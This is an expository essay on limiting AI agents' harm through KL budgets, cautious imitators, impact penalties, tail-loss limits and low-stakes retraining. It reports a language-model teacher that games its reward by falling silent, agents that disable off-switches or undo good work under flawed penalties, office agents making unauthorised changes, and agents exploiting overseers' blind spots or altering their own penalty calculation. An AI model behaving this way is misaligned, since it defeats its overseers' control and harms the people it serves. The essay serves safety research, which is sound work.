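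The theorem holds however safe the person is. It shows that a policy within the limit exists, but it doesn't show that training would find one. Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, and Cohen and colleagues treat it as a model of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning. They also assume, separately from the theorem, that earning almost the highest possible reward is dangerous, for example because an agent could get that much reward only by taking control of the process that provides it.

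An agent may not have to wait long for something new, and until then it can imitate the predictor without using any of its KL budget. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly with time, so more training data barely raises the KL limit that designers could safely allow. But their proof counts the arrival of a particular moment as an event, and a moment with a very short description could come after any real agent has stopped running. Their comparison with self-driving cars is more persuasive, because developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

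This result is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's view that imitating people is probably safe. If a predictor gives a dangerous switch a probability of one in a million, an agent that only samples from the predictor makes the switch one time in a million, whereas an optimiser looks for the switch because it increases its reward.

Replacing KL divergence with total variation would not help. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent maximising the proxy under a total variation limit raises the probability of only the actions that are best for the proxy, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted person. A KL limit at least excludes any action to which the reference gives zero probability.

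Making the predictor more confident can also destabilize training. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) took a model of expert behaviour that reached 60% of the best possible performance and varied only the spread of its predicted actions. As the spread shrank, the KL terms grew enormously and training became unstable, which slowed or prevented learning. As in the earlier steering example, a small shift adds more nats of KL divergence when the reference varies less. A predictor confident enough to exclude harm may therefore prevent improvement too.

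### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model close to the state of the art. One copy of the model played a student in a written conversation, and a trained agent played the teacher. A separate model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. The reference for the teacher was Mixtral itself. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

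The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token, but could not find a suitable size. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty stopped it from learning at all. So they built the limit into the agent, giving it a total KL budget for each conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

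With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and its empty replies earned a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget at the start. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used little more of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher used almost its whole budget on the same strategy but succeeded only some of the time.

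GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations and chose the better teacher in each.

| Comparison | Less optimised teacher judged better | Less optimised teacher judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Mixtral against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Untrained Mixtral against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total budgets the same, the average divergence per token halved. The 10-nat teacher was still silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often. The researchers advise developers to measure KL divergence over the whole conversation instead of per token.

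A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the reference does about one time in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in far fewer than one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data. If so, the agent was further from real people than from the model of them. Their estimate is plausible, but they did not measure it. The budget was also too loose for Pinsker's inequality to guarantee anything. Even with a perfect model of human conversation as the reference, 10 nats would allow a good deal of bad behaviour, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the loose budget from the effect of errors in the model.

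*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes the result as bad but not catastrophic, and both Mixtral and the training method as too weak to test the theorem directly. The experiment showed that an agent can steer a predictor into simple behaviour that few people would show, with only a small distance penalty. It did not show that the penalty is small because the behaviour maximises reward, since silence would be simple under any objective. When the paper appeared at a conference in July 2025, its abstract still called current systems too weak to show the exact failure. A stronger predictor would probably make fewer errors in familiar situations, but a stronger optimiser would be better at finding those that remain, so the Mixtral result does not show what happens as both improve.

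The silent teacher did little damage because its replies had low leverage. An agent that exploited the same kind of error while managing a company's servers could cause enormous losses. In both cases, the fault is that the model makes the harmful behaviour too likely, and leverage determines how much harm each occurrence does. Correcting the model would make the harm less likely but would not change the leverage of any decision.

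### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, an imitator based on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its most plausible explanations of the person's behaviour, instead of averaging the explanations. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person for help.

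Suppose three explanations remain after years of watching the engineer.

| Explanation | Weight | Probability of the routine command | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| B | 9% | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| C | 1% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary Bayesian average | | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| Lowest of the three | | 0.7 | 0 |

The ordinary predictor gives deleting the database a probability of 0.3%, which an optimiser could increase. The cautious imitator chooses the routine command 70% of the time and asks for help the other 30%. It gives deletion zero probability, so no agent with a finite KL divergence from this imitator can delete the database.

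If the true explanation is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. An agent's KL divergence from the person is then at most its divergence from the imitator, so any limit on divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the person. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

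The guarantee requires human attention. The imitator's requests become rarer over time, in the sense that the cubes of its request probabilities have a finite sum, but the requests can still continue forever. If the probability at step t were t^(−0.4), for example, the imitator would make about 6,600 requests in its first million steps. An agent constrained to stay close to this reference would also sometimes have to stop and wait for a person, and might never perform as well as an agent free to act in ways no person would.

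Nobody could run the exact method, because there are too many explanations to consider. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible. The guarantee fails if none of the models represents the true explanation.

To keep the true explanation, designers may have to keep many others. Keeping it with 99% confidence requires a threshold below a hundredth of its initial weight, and the number of explanations that pass can be as large as 1 divided by the threshold. Each of them can block an action. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen, writing as michaelcohen (2021), discussed this problem with Paul Christiano, who worried about explanations that predict a person perfectly until a moment when a wrong prediction would be disastrous. Christiano thought the true explanation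 might well need 100 more bits than a harmful one, and so start with about 10^30 times less weight. The method would be unworkable if the number of requests for help grew in proportion.

Cohen expected the true explanation to be the shorter one, because a harmful one must compute both what the person would do and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of the parts it runs, for instance when it searches for that part instead of containing it. Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, sketched a rule that would need fewer requests for help when the person's behaviour is fully predictable. Christiano accepted the sketch for that case, but warned that running many explanations at once could still take a great deal of computation, and that many AI systems might stop to ask for help at the same moment.

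## Measuring consequences instead of distance

According to the argument from high-leverage actions, designers should limit an agent's effects on the world rather than how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy. This requires an *impact measure*, a score of how much an action changes the world, or changes what can still be achieved in it, compared with some baseline.

Suppose an agent has to free space on a server's full disk, which holds the only backup of a company's database. The agent can do nothing, move the backup to an archive, or delete it. Under the proxy, deleting earns 1 point, moving earns 0.9 because it takes longer, and doing nothing earns 0. The agent can restore an archived backup but not a deleted one.

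### Comparing the world with and without the agent

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an AI system the objective:

U = u − μ × R

Here u is the ordinary goal, R is a penalty for impact, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline is a world in which nobody ever switched the system on. The designers could give that world a definite probability by sending the switch-on signal through a wire with a tiny chance of interruption. R then compares the future if the signal arrives with the future if it doesn't.

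Any act changes the position of some atoms, so Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world by coarse features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of feature values is a cell w, and one version of the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

R = max over w of |P(w | switched on) − P(w | never switched on)|

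Suppose the only feature is whether the backup exists next week, and it would exist with probability 99.9% if nobody had switched the agent on. R is 0.999 if the agent is certain to delete the backup, and 0 if the agent moves the backup to an equally reliable archive.

Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of features, so that a system can't gain great power without disturbing some of them. With so many cells, however, this formula can miss a complete change. Suppose the future is equally likely to fall into any of a million cells without the agent, and into any of a million different cells with it. The two sets of possible futures don't overlap, yet no cell's probability changes by more than one in a million. Adding up the absolute differences over all cells and halving the total fixes this, and the result is the total variation distance between the two distributions of outcomes.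 Low impact is then also measured as a distance between distributions, but it compares outcomes instead of actions, and its baseline is a world without the agent instead of a reference policy. Occupancy measures fall between the two approaches, since they record the situations that actions lead to but compare them with those the reference policy leads to.

### Counting what remains possible

Another approach penalises the loss of options. Let R(x; y) be the highest probability with which an agent in state x could ever get to state y. The simplest penalty is 1 − R(current state; baseline state), which is large if the agent can't get back to the baseline. But this penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since the agent can't restore the baseline in either case. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*,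 instead average the loss of reachability over all states:

penalty = (1/number of states) × sum over all s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The backup can be on the server, in the archive, or deleted. If the agent does nothing, all three states remain reachable. Moving the backup also leaves all three reachable, so the penalty is 0. Deleting it leaves only one reachable, so the penalty is 2/3.

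This *relative reachability* penalty grows with the damage, but not in proportion to it. With ten such backups there are 59,049 states. Deleting one backup puts two thirds of them out of reach, and deleting all ten puts all but one out of reach, so the penalty for deleting all ten is only about 1.5 times the penalty for deleting one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could correct this if designers knew the right weights.

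Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In their *attainable utility preservation*, designers choose some auxiliary goals, and Qᵢ(a) is the best score on goal i that the agent could still achieve after taking action a. The agent then maximises:

proxy reward − λ × [sum of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|] / [sum of Qᵢ(do nothing)]

The table gives invented scores for three auxiliary goals in the backup example.

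| | Do nothing | Move backup | Delete backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the database on request | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Store a large new file | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Answer customers' emails | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Change divided by 2.8 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.43 |

With λ = 1, moving the backup scores 0.9 − 0.11 = 0.79 and deleting it scores 1 − 0.43 = 0.57, so the agent moves it. Any λ between about 0.31 and 8.4 gives the same result. The agent deletes the backup if λ is below that range and does nothing if λ is above it.

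The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch, because the agent can achieve more afterwards than if it had allowed the shutdown.

### Limits on expected and tail loss

Designers who can put a price on outcomes could limit expected loss directly. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the live database fails before the next backup, and a failure costs $10 million without a backup and $10,000 with one. Deleting the backup then has an expected loss of $10,000, compared with $10 for moving it. A limit of $1,000 on expected loss would allow only the move.

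An expected-loss limit treats a guaranteed $10,000 fee as equal to deleting the backup, which has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 million loss. A *tail-loss* limit caps the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. (Financial risk managers call this average the conditional value at risk.) In the worst 1% of cases, the fee still costs $10,000, but deleting the backup costs an average of $1 million, because a tenth of those cases involve the $10 million loss.

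Under a ratio cap of 100, the worst an agent can do is take only the most harmful 1% of what the reference policy does. Its expected loss then equals the reference's tail loss, meaning its average loss in the worst 1% of cases. If designers could establish that this tail loss was at most $1,000, they would know that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also had an expected loss of at most $1,000. They would not need to predict the quantilizer's actions, but they would need a good estimate of the reference's tail loss, which a few uneventful years of data can't provide.

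These limits have to be set on the true loss, not a proxy for it. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising risk can keep an agent away from low-reward states but doesn't protect anything the reward leaves out. If the proxy counts only free disk space, the agent incurs no risk penalty for deleting the backup.

### Experiments in simulated worlds

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five small grid worlds. In each world the agent had a simple task and could cause one side effect: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt that would break it, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

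| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
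| Attainable utility, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Turner and colleagues picked the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough. They infer that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others, so that protecting arbitrary goals often protects the right one. They attribute relative reachability's two failures to its baseline and its omission of gains, not to its use of states instead of goals. Krakovna and colleagues' results support the explanation about the baseline. Their revised version of relative reachability, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, passed their own vase test.

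The full attainable utility method had a perfect model of each world. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test, because shutdown came a step or more after the decision that led to it. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the weight of each penalty by its effect on true performance, which real designers can't observe.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a set of much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, and simple patterns can grow chaotically. The agent earned points for creating grey cells or removing red ones, and could damage green patterns just by walking near them. The penalty used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration.

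| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder penalty applied to every cell that differed from its starting value. An agent with this penalty caused fewer side effects than one with the attainable utility penalty in the second and fourth of these tasks, but earned less reward. Where new cells appeared at random, it wandered about and usually earned nothing.

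These experiments show that an impact penalty can prevent much damage that nobody listed in advance, but not that it prevents the worst damage. The SafeLife scores measured the average disturbance to green patterns, mostly in the worlds where the agents had trained. Turner and colleagues advise developers against relying blindly on any side-effect penalty, however well tested.

Easily reversible actions provably incur only a light penalty. Suppose the agent can undo an action in k steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, the action changes the attainable value of any goal by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.97, as in SafeLife, total value cannot exceed about 33. An action that takes one step to undo changes it by at most 1, and one that takes ten steps changes it by at most 8.8.

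### Scores for language-model agents

Nobody can list all the states of an office computer network, so work on language-model agents uses rougher scores. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation by replacing the auxiliary goals with overseers, which may be smaller language models. Each overseer i gives every proposed action a a score qᵢ(a). The agent chooses the action with the highest value of:

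agent's own score − λ × sum over all overseers of |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(safe default)|

After each decision, a controller raises λ if the decision caused harm and lowers it slightly if it didn't. Overman and Bayati tested this in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each monitored one ethical dimension of its play, such as honesty or fairness. The table gives averages over ten runs of one game.

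| Target rate of avoidable violations | Actual rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target cut violations substantially without reducing reward. A language model judged what counted as a violation, so the rates depend on its judgement. In a separate test on software tasks, weaker overseers held a stronger agent close to the target rate even when that agent had secret instructions to plant flaws. But the controller received feedback after every decision on whether the chosen program was flawed, and a company would seldom have feedback that prompt and reliable.

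Let each decision cause a loss between 0 and 1, and let α be the target for the average. Write λ₀ for the starting weight, λ* for a weight at which the agent always takes the safe default, and η for the size of the controller's adjustments. Overman and Bayati prove that over n decisions:

total loss ≤ α × n + (λ* − λ₀)/η + 1

If the agent starts with no penalty, the last two terms add up to at least 1. The bound therefore never rules out one complete disaster, however low the target. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

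Other researchers classify actions by how reversible they are. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system whose developers mark each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system needs the user's approval for any always-irreversible action, such as uploading a file, and uses a language model to decide whether a possibly irreversible one needs approval. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates actions that change nothing, actions with an exact inverse, actions that someone can compensate for at a cost, and actions with no remedy. It argues that a better model can't reduce the cost of undoing an action, because that cost depends on the tools. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) also covers reversibility classes for agents' actions and cites relative reachability.

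*POLAR* (2026) turns such classes into numbers. In the table, w is a weight attached to the tool's description, and the last column shows how the classes might apply to the backup.

| Type of effect | Reversibility score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Has an exact inverse | w | Moving the backup |
| Reversible while some condition holds | w if it holds, otherwise 0 | Deleting it with a 48-hour grace period |
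| Someone can compensate, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) | Deleting it when other records survive |
| Uses something up for good | 0 | Deleting it permanently |
| Affects the outside world | 0 | Emailing a customer |

The last two rows show a weakness of reversibility as a measure of harm. A polite email and the permanent loss of a database get the same score, even though their leverage is very different.

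*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects instead of trying to prevent them. It gave 201 office tasks to 11 leading models and compared every change they made with what the user had authorised. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, but it was still 8.4% in unambiguous tasks with a built-in trap. An evaluator who checked only whether the agent had completed the task would miss all of these changes. The benchmark could count them because its designers had specified the authorised changes for each task, which is easier in a test than in a real office.

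### Baselines that reward the wrong thing

An impact measure needs a baseline, and a bad one can make the agent's behaviour worse. Suppose a company deletes customers' backups after 30 days, as a privacy rule requires. If the baseline is the starting state, in which the backups exist, the agent is penalised when they expire and can avoid the penalty by blocking the deletion. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with the example of a sushi restaurant. When the agent was penalised for losing reachability or attainable utility relative to the starting state, it took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it.

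If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, the agent may have a reason to undo its own good work. Suppose the agent earns a reward for saving a backup that a faulty script was about to delete. In the baseline the backup is gone, so the agent incurs a penalty as long as the backup exists. Once it has collected the reward, it can end the penalty by deleting the backup.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, but it also removes the incentive to undo the effects of earlier actions. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens a front door on its way to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove that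 penalty. Under attainable utility preservation, closing the door could even add a second penalty, since that also changes what the agent can achieve.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If the agent is driving a car, doing nothing leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee also spills in the baseline, where the car crashes.

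Lindner and colleagues suggest partial remedies. A causal model of the task could separate its intended results, such as the backup surviving, from the means of achieving them, such as the open door, so that the agent has a reason to reverse only the means. This works best for tasks with a definite end, and designers would have to supply the causal model. For the car, experts could define a safe default, such as following the road. But a safe default is a kind of reference policy, so designers would again need an example of acceptable conduct, though they would use it to compare results instead of probabilities of action.

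### The need for some choice of values

An impact measure is meant to spare designers from listing everything they care about, but they still have to list some of it. Naiff and Goel (2023) review the proposed measures in *Low-impact agency* and call a formal definition of low impact elusive. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help, because a kilogram of either counts the same.

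The best reply is that in the grid worlds, agents with random auxiliary goals avoided damage that no designer had described. But this works only if the damage changes the goals' scores. Without "restore the database" in the table of auxiliary goals, moving the backup and deleting it each change the remaining scores by 0.2. The agent would then delete the backup at any λ low enough for it to act at all. Adding goals doesn't always help. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues were surprised that agents with four or eight auxiliary goals performed poorly, possibly because the goals' values were hard for the networks to estimate.

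Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of features is easier to write than a list of values. Designers can include air pressure in Dhaka because a system taking over the world would probably disturb it, without deciding whether higher pressure would be good or bad. The list may help against a system that tries to take control of everything, but it gives little protection against an agent that deletes one company's backup, because the deletion wouldn't affect Dhaka's air pressure or Shanghai's stock prices.

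### Chaos

In a chaotic environment, almost any act eventually changes many details, so a penalty that compares exact futures would discourage the agent from doing anything. Lowering the penalty's weight enough to let the agent work could also allow real damage. Lindner and colleagues add that the problem grows as the agent gets better at predicting detailed consequences, because it then counts more differences.

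Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI system that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly as a result, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They don't want to call the breakfast high-impact, because many trivial events could have swung such a close election. So they compare probabilities before the event. If Alice had a 50% chance of winning whatever the voter ate, the measured impact is zero.

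This works as long as nobody can predict the effect. If the system knew that apricots would win the vote for Alice, the two probabilities would differ greatly and the penalty would rise, as it should. The penalty depends on what the system can foresee, which fits the earlier distinction between sensitivity and leverage. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no practical method that compared such probabilities. Coarse features are easier to use, but small disturbances can still grow enough to change them, for instance by altering the weather.

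### Forecasts as another proxy

All these measures require a forecast, except a count of damage already done. Suppose the agent that deleted PocketOS's live database really expected to affect only the test copy. A penalty based on that forecast would have been small, and the agent would have gone ahead.

Errors in an impact measure are worse if the agent searches for them. Suppose an overseer wrongly scores 1% of harmful plans as harmless. If the agent proposes one harmful plan, the overseer will probably catch it. If the agent can compare 1,000 harmful plans, about ten will have no penalty, and an agent that picks the best combined score will choose one of them if they also score well on the proxy. The impact measure is then also a proxy subject to Goodhart's law. A system that calculates its own penalty might also alter the calculation. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that it could change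 the program that supplies its probabilities, especially if the designers defined the penalty as the output of a particular device.

Independent overseers help if they make different mistakes, but their quality also matters. Overman and Bayati show that a penalty weight λ of B/κ is enough to block every harmful action. Here B is the most that any action can gain over the safe default on the agent's own score, and κ is the smallest total penalty, before multiplying by λ, that the overseers give any harmful action. If B is 1 and κ is 0.1, the weight must be 10. If the overseers barely penalize some harmful action and κ is 0.001, the weight must be 1,000, and the agent may then refuse most useful work too. If they score a harmful action exactly like the default, no weight is large enough to guarantee that the agent avoids it.

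### Work that requires large effects

Curing a disease or rebuilding a company's software changes a great deal, so a strict impact limit would forbid it. Designers can instead penalize impact and let a high enough reward outweigh the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of an omelette, which an agent can't make without breaking eggs. But when the reward is a flawed proxy, harmful plans may also earn enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

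There may be no weight that allows useful work and blocks the harm. Suppose the proxy awards 1 point for deleting the backup but only 0.2 for moving it, because moving is slow. Moving scores higher than deleting only if λ is above 2.5, but higher than doing nothing only if λ is below 1.9. Designers who started with a high λ and gradually reduced it would see the agent do nothing until λ fell to about 2.3, and then delete the backup. Armstrong and Levinstein warn of such a jump from inaction to danger, and recommend capping the ordinary goal at a level that isn't hard to reach. If the proxy awarded at most 0.2 points, the agent would move the backup at any positive λ below 1.9. To set the cap, designers would need to know roughly what careful work can achieve, as they would when capping a quantilizer's proxy.

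Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest exempting one intended effect from the penalty. Suppose an AI system recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and its owners announce success if that stock outperforms the rest. A random choice would succeed one time in 1,000. The penalty compares only worlds in which the owners announce success, so the system can make success likely without being penalized, as long as everything else looks as it would after a lucky guess. In another scheme, two systems each calculate one coordinate for a laser that will deflect an asteroid. Each system's impact is calculated as if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss and the system's answer would have little effect. The scheme fails if either system can observe that the other is running.

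A limit on an agent's distance from a reference policy allows large effects more readily if the reference policy also produces them. If the reference policy is to act as an experienced engineer would, an agent can build a factory the way the engineer would and stay close to that policy, however much the factory changes the landscape.

### What designers must know

The conclusion that designers should measure consequences *instead of* distance is therefore too strong. The two approaches require different knowledge, and which is easier to apply depends on the case.

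| Limit | What designers must know | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Both policies' probabilities and the range of possible losses | A limit on the rise in expected loss |
| Ratio cap | Both policies' probabilities and the reference's expected loss, with no negative losses | Expected loss of at most the cap times the reference's |
| Low impact | The right features, and their probabilities with and without the agent | Little change in those features |
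| Relative reachability | Which states lead to which, a good baseline, and suitable weights | Few valuable options lost |
| Attainable utility | Goals that include what matters, their attainable values, and a good baseline | Little change in the ability to achieve those goals |
| Expected or tail loss | The probability and cost of each outcome | A limit on the loss itself |

Calculating a distance requires no model of the world and no list of values. A program can compare two language models' probabilities for the next command without any information about databases, customers or money. Designers apply their values when they choose the reference, because they have to judge its past conduct acceptable. They also need the loss figures in the table, but not a separate forecast for each action.

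In the earlier example of the comparison sign, a ratio cap of 5 excludes the agent, which types the wrong sign ten times as often as the programmer, even if nobody has worked out what the sign does. A limit of $100 on expected loss would also exclude the agent, whose expected loss is $500, but only if someone knew its error rate and the cost of an error. A reversibility score would probably miss the problem because anyone can correct the sign in a moment, and the harm comes later if nobody does. An agent that wrongly believed the sign was correct would also forecast no harm. But the ratio cap would also exclude an agent for choosing a harmless variable name ten times as often as the programmer.

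An action can be close to a reference model's behaviour and still do serious harm. Suppose an engineer frees disk space by deleting a backup half the time, because there is usually a second copy elsewhere, but this time there isn't one. A reference model that predicts the engineer's actions without checking for other copies still gives deletion a probability of 50%. An agent that always deletes has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from this reference and a probability ratio of 2, so a cap of 5 on the ratio allows it. A consequence measure that tracks copies would penalise the deletion heavily. If the reference model also accounts for copies, and the engineer never deletes the last one, the agent's KL divergence is infinite and any finite limit blocks it.

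Suppose the agent finds a new compression tool that would free the space and keep the backup intact. The engineer has never used it, so the KL divergence is again infinite, and a strict limit blocks the safest solution. A limit based on an accurate measure of consequences would allow it, but someone would have to know that the tool preserves the data.

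## Lowering the stakes of each decision

Designers can also keep a limit on distance and reduce the other factor in the basic guarantee, the range of possible losses. Suppose they want to keep the agent's extra expected loss to at most $1,000, and the worst possible loss is $1 billion. Limiting total variation to one in a million is enough. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of at most 2 × 10^(−12) nats ensures this, but an agent that close would be almost a copy of the reference. If the company first sends each of the agent's changes to only 1% of its customers, and this cuts the worst loss to $10 million, the limit on total variation can be 100 times larger and the limit on KL divergence 10,000 times larger.

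| Worst possible loss | Sufficient limit on total variation | Sufficient limit on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.000001 | 2 × 10^(−12) nats |
| $10 million | 0.0001 | 2 × 10^(−8) nats |
| $100,000 | 0.01 | 0.0002 nats |
| $10,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 nats |

The limits in the KL column hold for any reference. If the loss is all or nothing, and designers know that the reference causes it at most once in a billion decisions, they can allow about 0.000006 nats with $1 billion at stake and 0.001 nats with $10 million at stake. These limits are much looser than those in the column, but the staged release loosens them by a smaller factor, about 180.

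The staged release works only if someone notices a fault and stops the release. If the company sent the change to 100 groups of customers in turn without checking, each decision would put $10 million at risk instead of $1 billion, but a bad change would still cost $1 billion in total. If a check after the first group misses 1% of faults, a bad change costs about $20 million on average ($10 million plus 1% of the remaining $990 million), though it could still cost the full $1 billion.

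### The low-stakes setting

Paul Christiano's 2021 post *low stakes alignment* describes a setting in which no small number of decisions matters much. In this setting, no decision has leverage greater than ρ, and developers can train the system on everything up to decision t before it makes decision t + k. The system can therefore do at most about ρ × k damage before developers retrain it.

The goal is for the system to do almost as well over T decisions as an *aligned* one, meaning a system of similar ability that acts as its developers want:

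shortfall ≤ constant × ρ × k × √T

The average per decision shrinks, even though the total can keep growing. In the table, the constant is 1, ρ is $100, and k is 1,000.

| Decisions | Limit on total shortfall | Average per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100 million | $100 |
| 100 million | $1 billion | $10 |
| 10 billion | $10 billion | $1 |

The first row adds no information because no decision can lose more than $100 anyway. With this constant, the bound becomes informative only after k² decisions, so halving the delay cuts that number to a quarter.

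Christiano's argument for the bound resembles the performance difference lemma. For k = 1, let U_t(y) be the expected value if the system chooses y at step t and an aligned system makes every later choice.

1. An aligned system would achieve U_1(aligned choice). The real system achieves U_T(real choice), where T is the last step.
2. Making the real choice at step t and acting well afterwards is the same as reaching step t + 1 and making the aligned choice there. So U_t(real choice) equals U_{t+1}(aligned choice).
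3. The values in between cancel, and the shortfall is the sum over all steps of U_t(aligned choice) − U_t(real choice).
4. Each term compares two choices in a situation that the system actually reached, so developers can train on it. If the training loss is *convex*, meaning bowl-shaped with no false bottoms, a standard theorem limits the sum to the order of √T for a learner that adjusts its model slightly after each example.

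Neural networks don't have convex losses, so step 4 is not a proof for them. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold because failures of optimisation should hurt aligned and unaligned systems alike, provided the aligned one is not much harder to find. He also says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this.

Developers can handle shifts in the distribution by retraining, without having to anticipate new situations. The system may behave badly in a new situation until they retrain it, but by assumption the damage is small. If an error in the server agent's rare faulty setting cost $100 instead of $10 million, the company wouldn't have to search for the setting in tests. It could wait for the setting to turn up and train on the result.

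This approach needs accurate feedback. Step 4 assumes that developers can calculate U exactly, and Christiano studies the setting to isolate the problem of finding a good objective. Retraining on a flawed proxy can reinforce bad behavior. For example, OpenAI's reward based on users' ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The AI systems must also be unable to corrupt the training process before the next round.

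A limit on distance can reduce the damage while developers wait. Suppose the total variation distance from the reference is at most 0.01 in every situation, and no choice can change the value of what follows by more than $100 when the reference takes over afterwards. Then the extra expected loss over 1,000 decisions is at most 1,000 × 0.01 × $100 = $1,000. Without the limit on distance, the bound would be $100,000.

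### Harm in a thousand pieces

Christiano warns that low-stakes decisions can still add up to a very dangerous situation. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, things can get steadily worse without any sudden disaster. Developers who don't recognise the steps as harmful will not train the systems to avoid them.

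A reader's notes, *low vs high stakes alignment*, question how the definition assigns blame. Suppose a catastrophe requires 100 preconditions, none of them harmful alone. The notes leave open whether this counts as low-stakes, but under Christiano's definition it does not if the system can complete the set. An aligned system would stop at 99, so the leverage of the choice that completes the set is the full harm of the catastrophe. Designers who examined the same action when only three preconditions held would find almost no leverage. Because an action's stakes depend on what has already happened, designers can't certify it as low-stakes once and for all.

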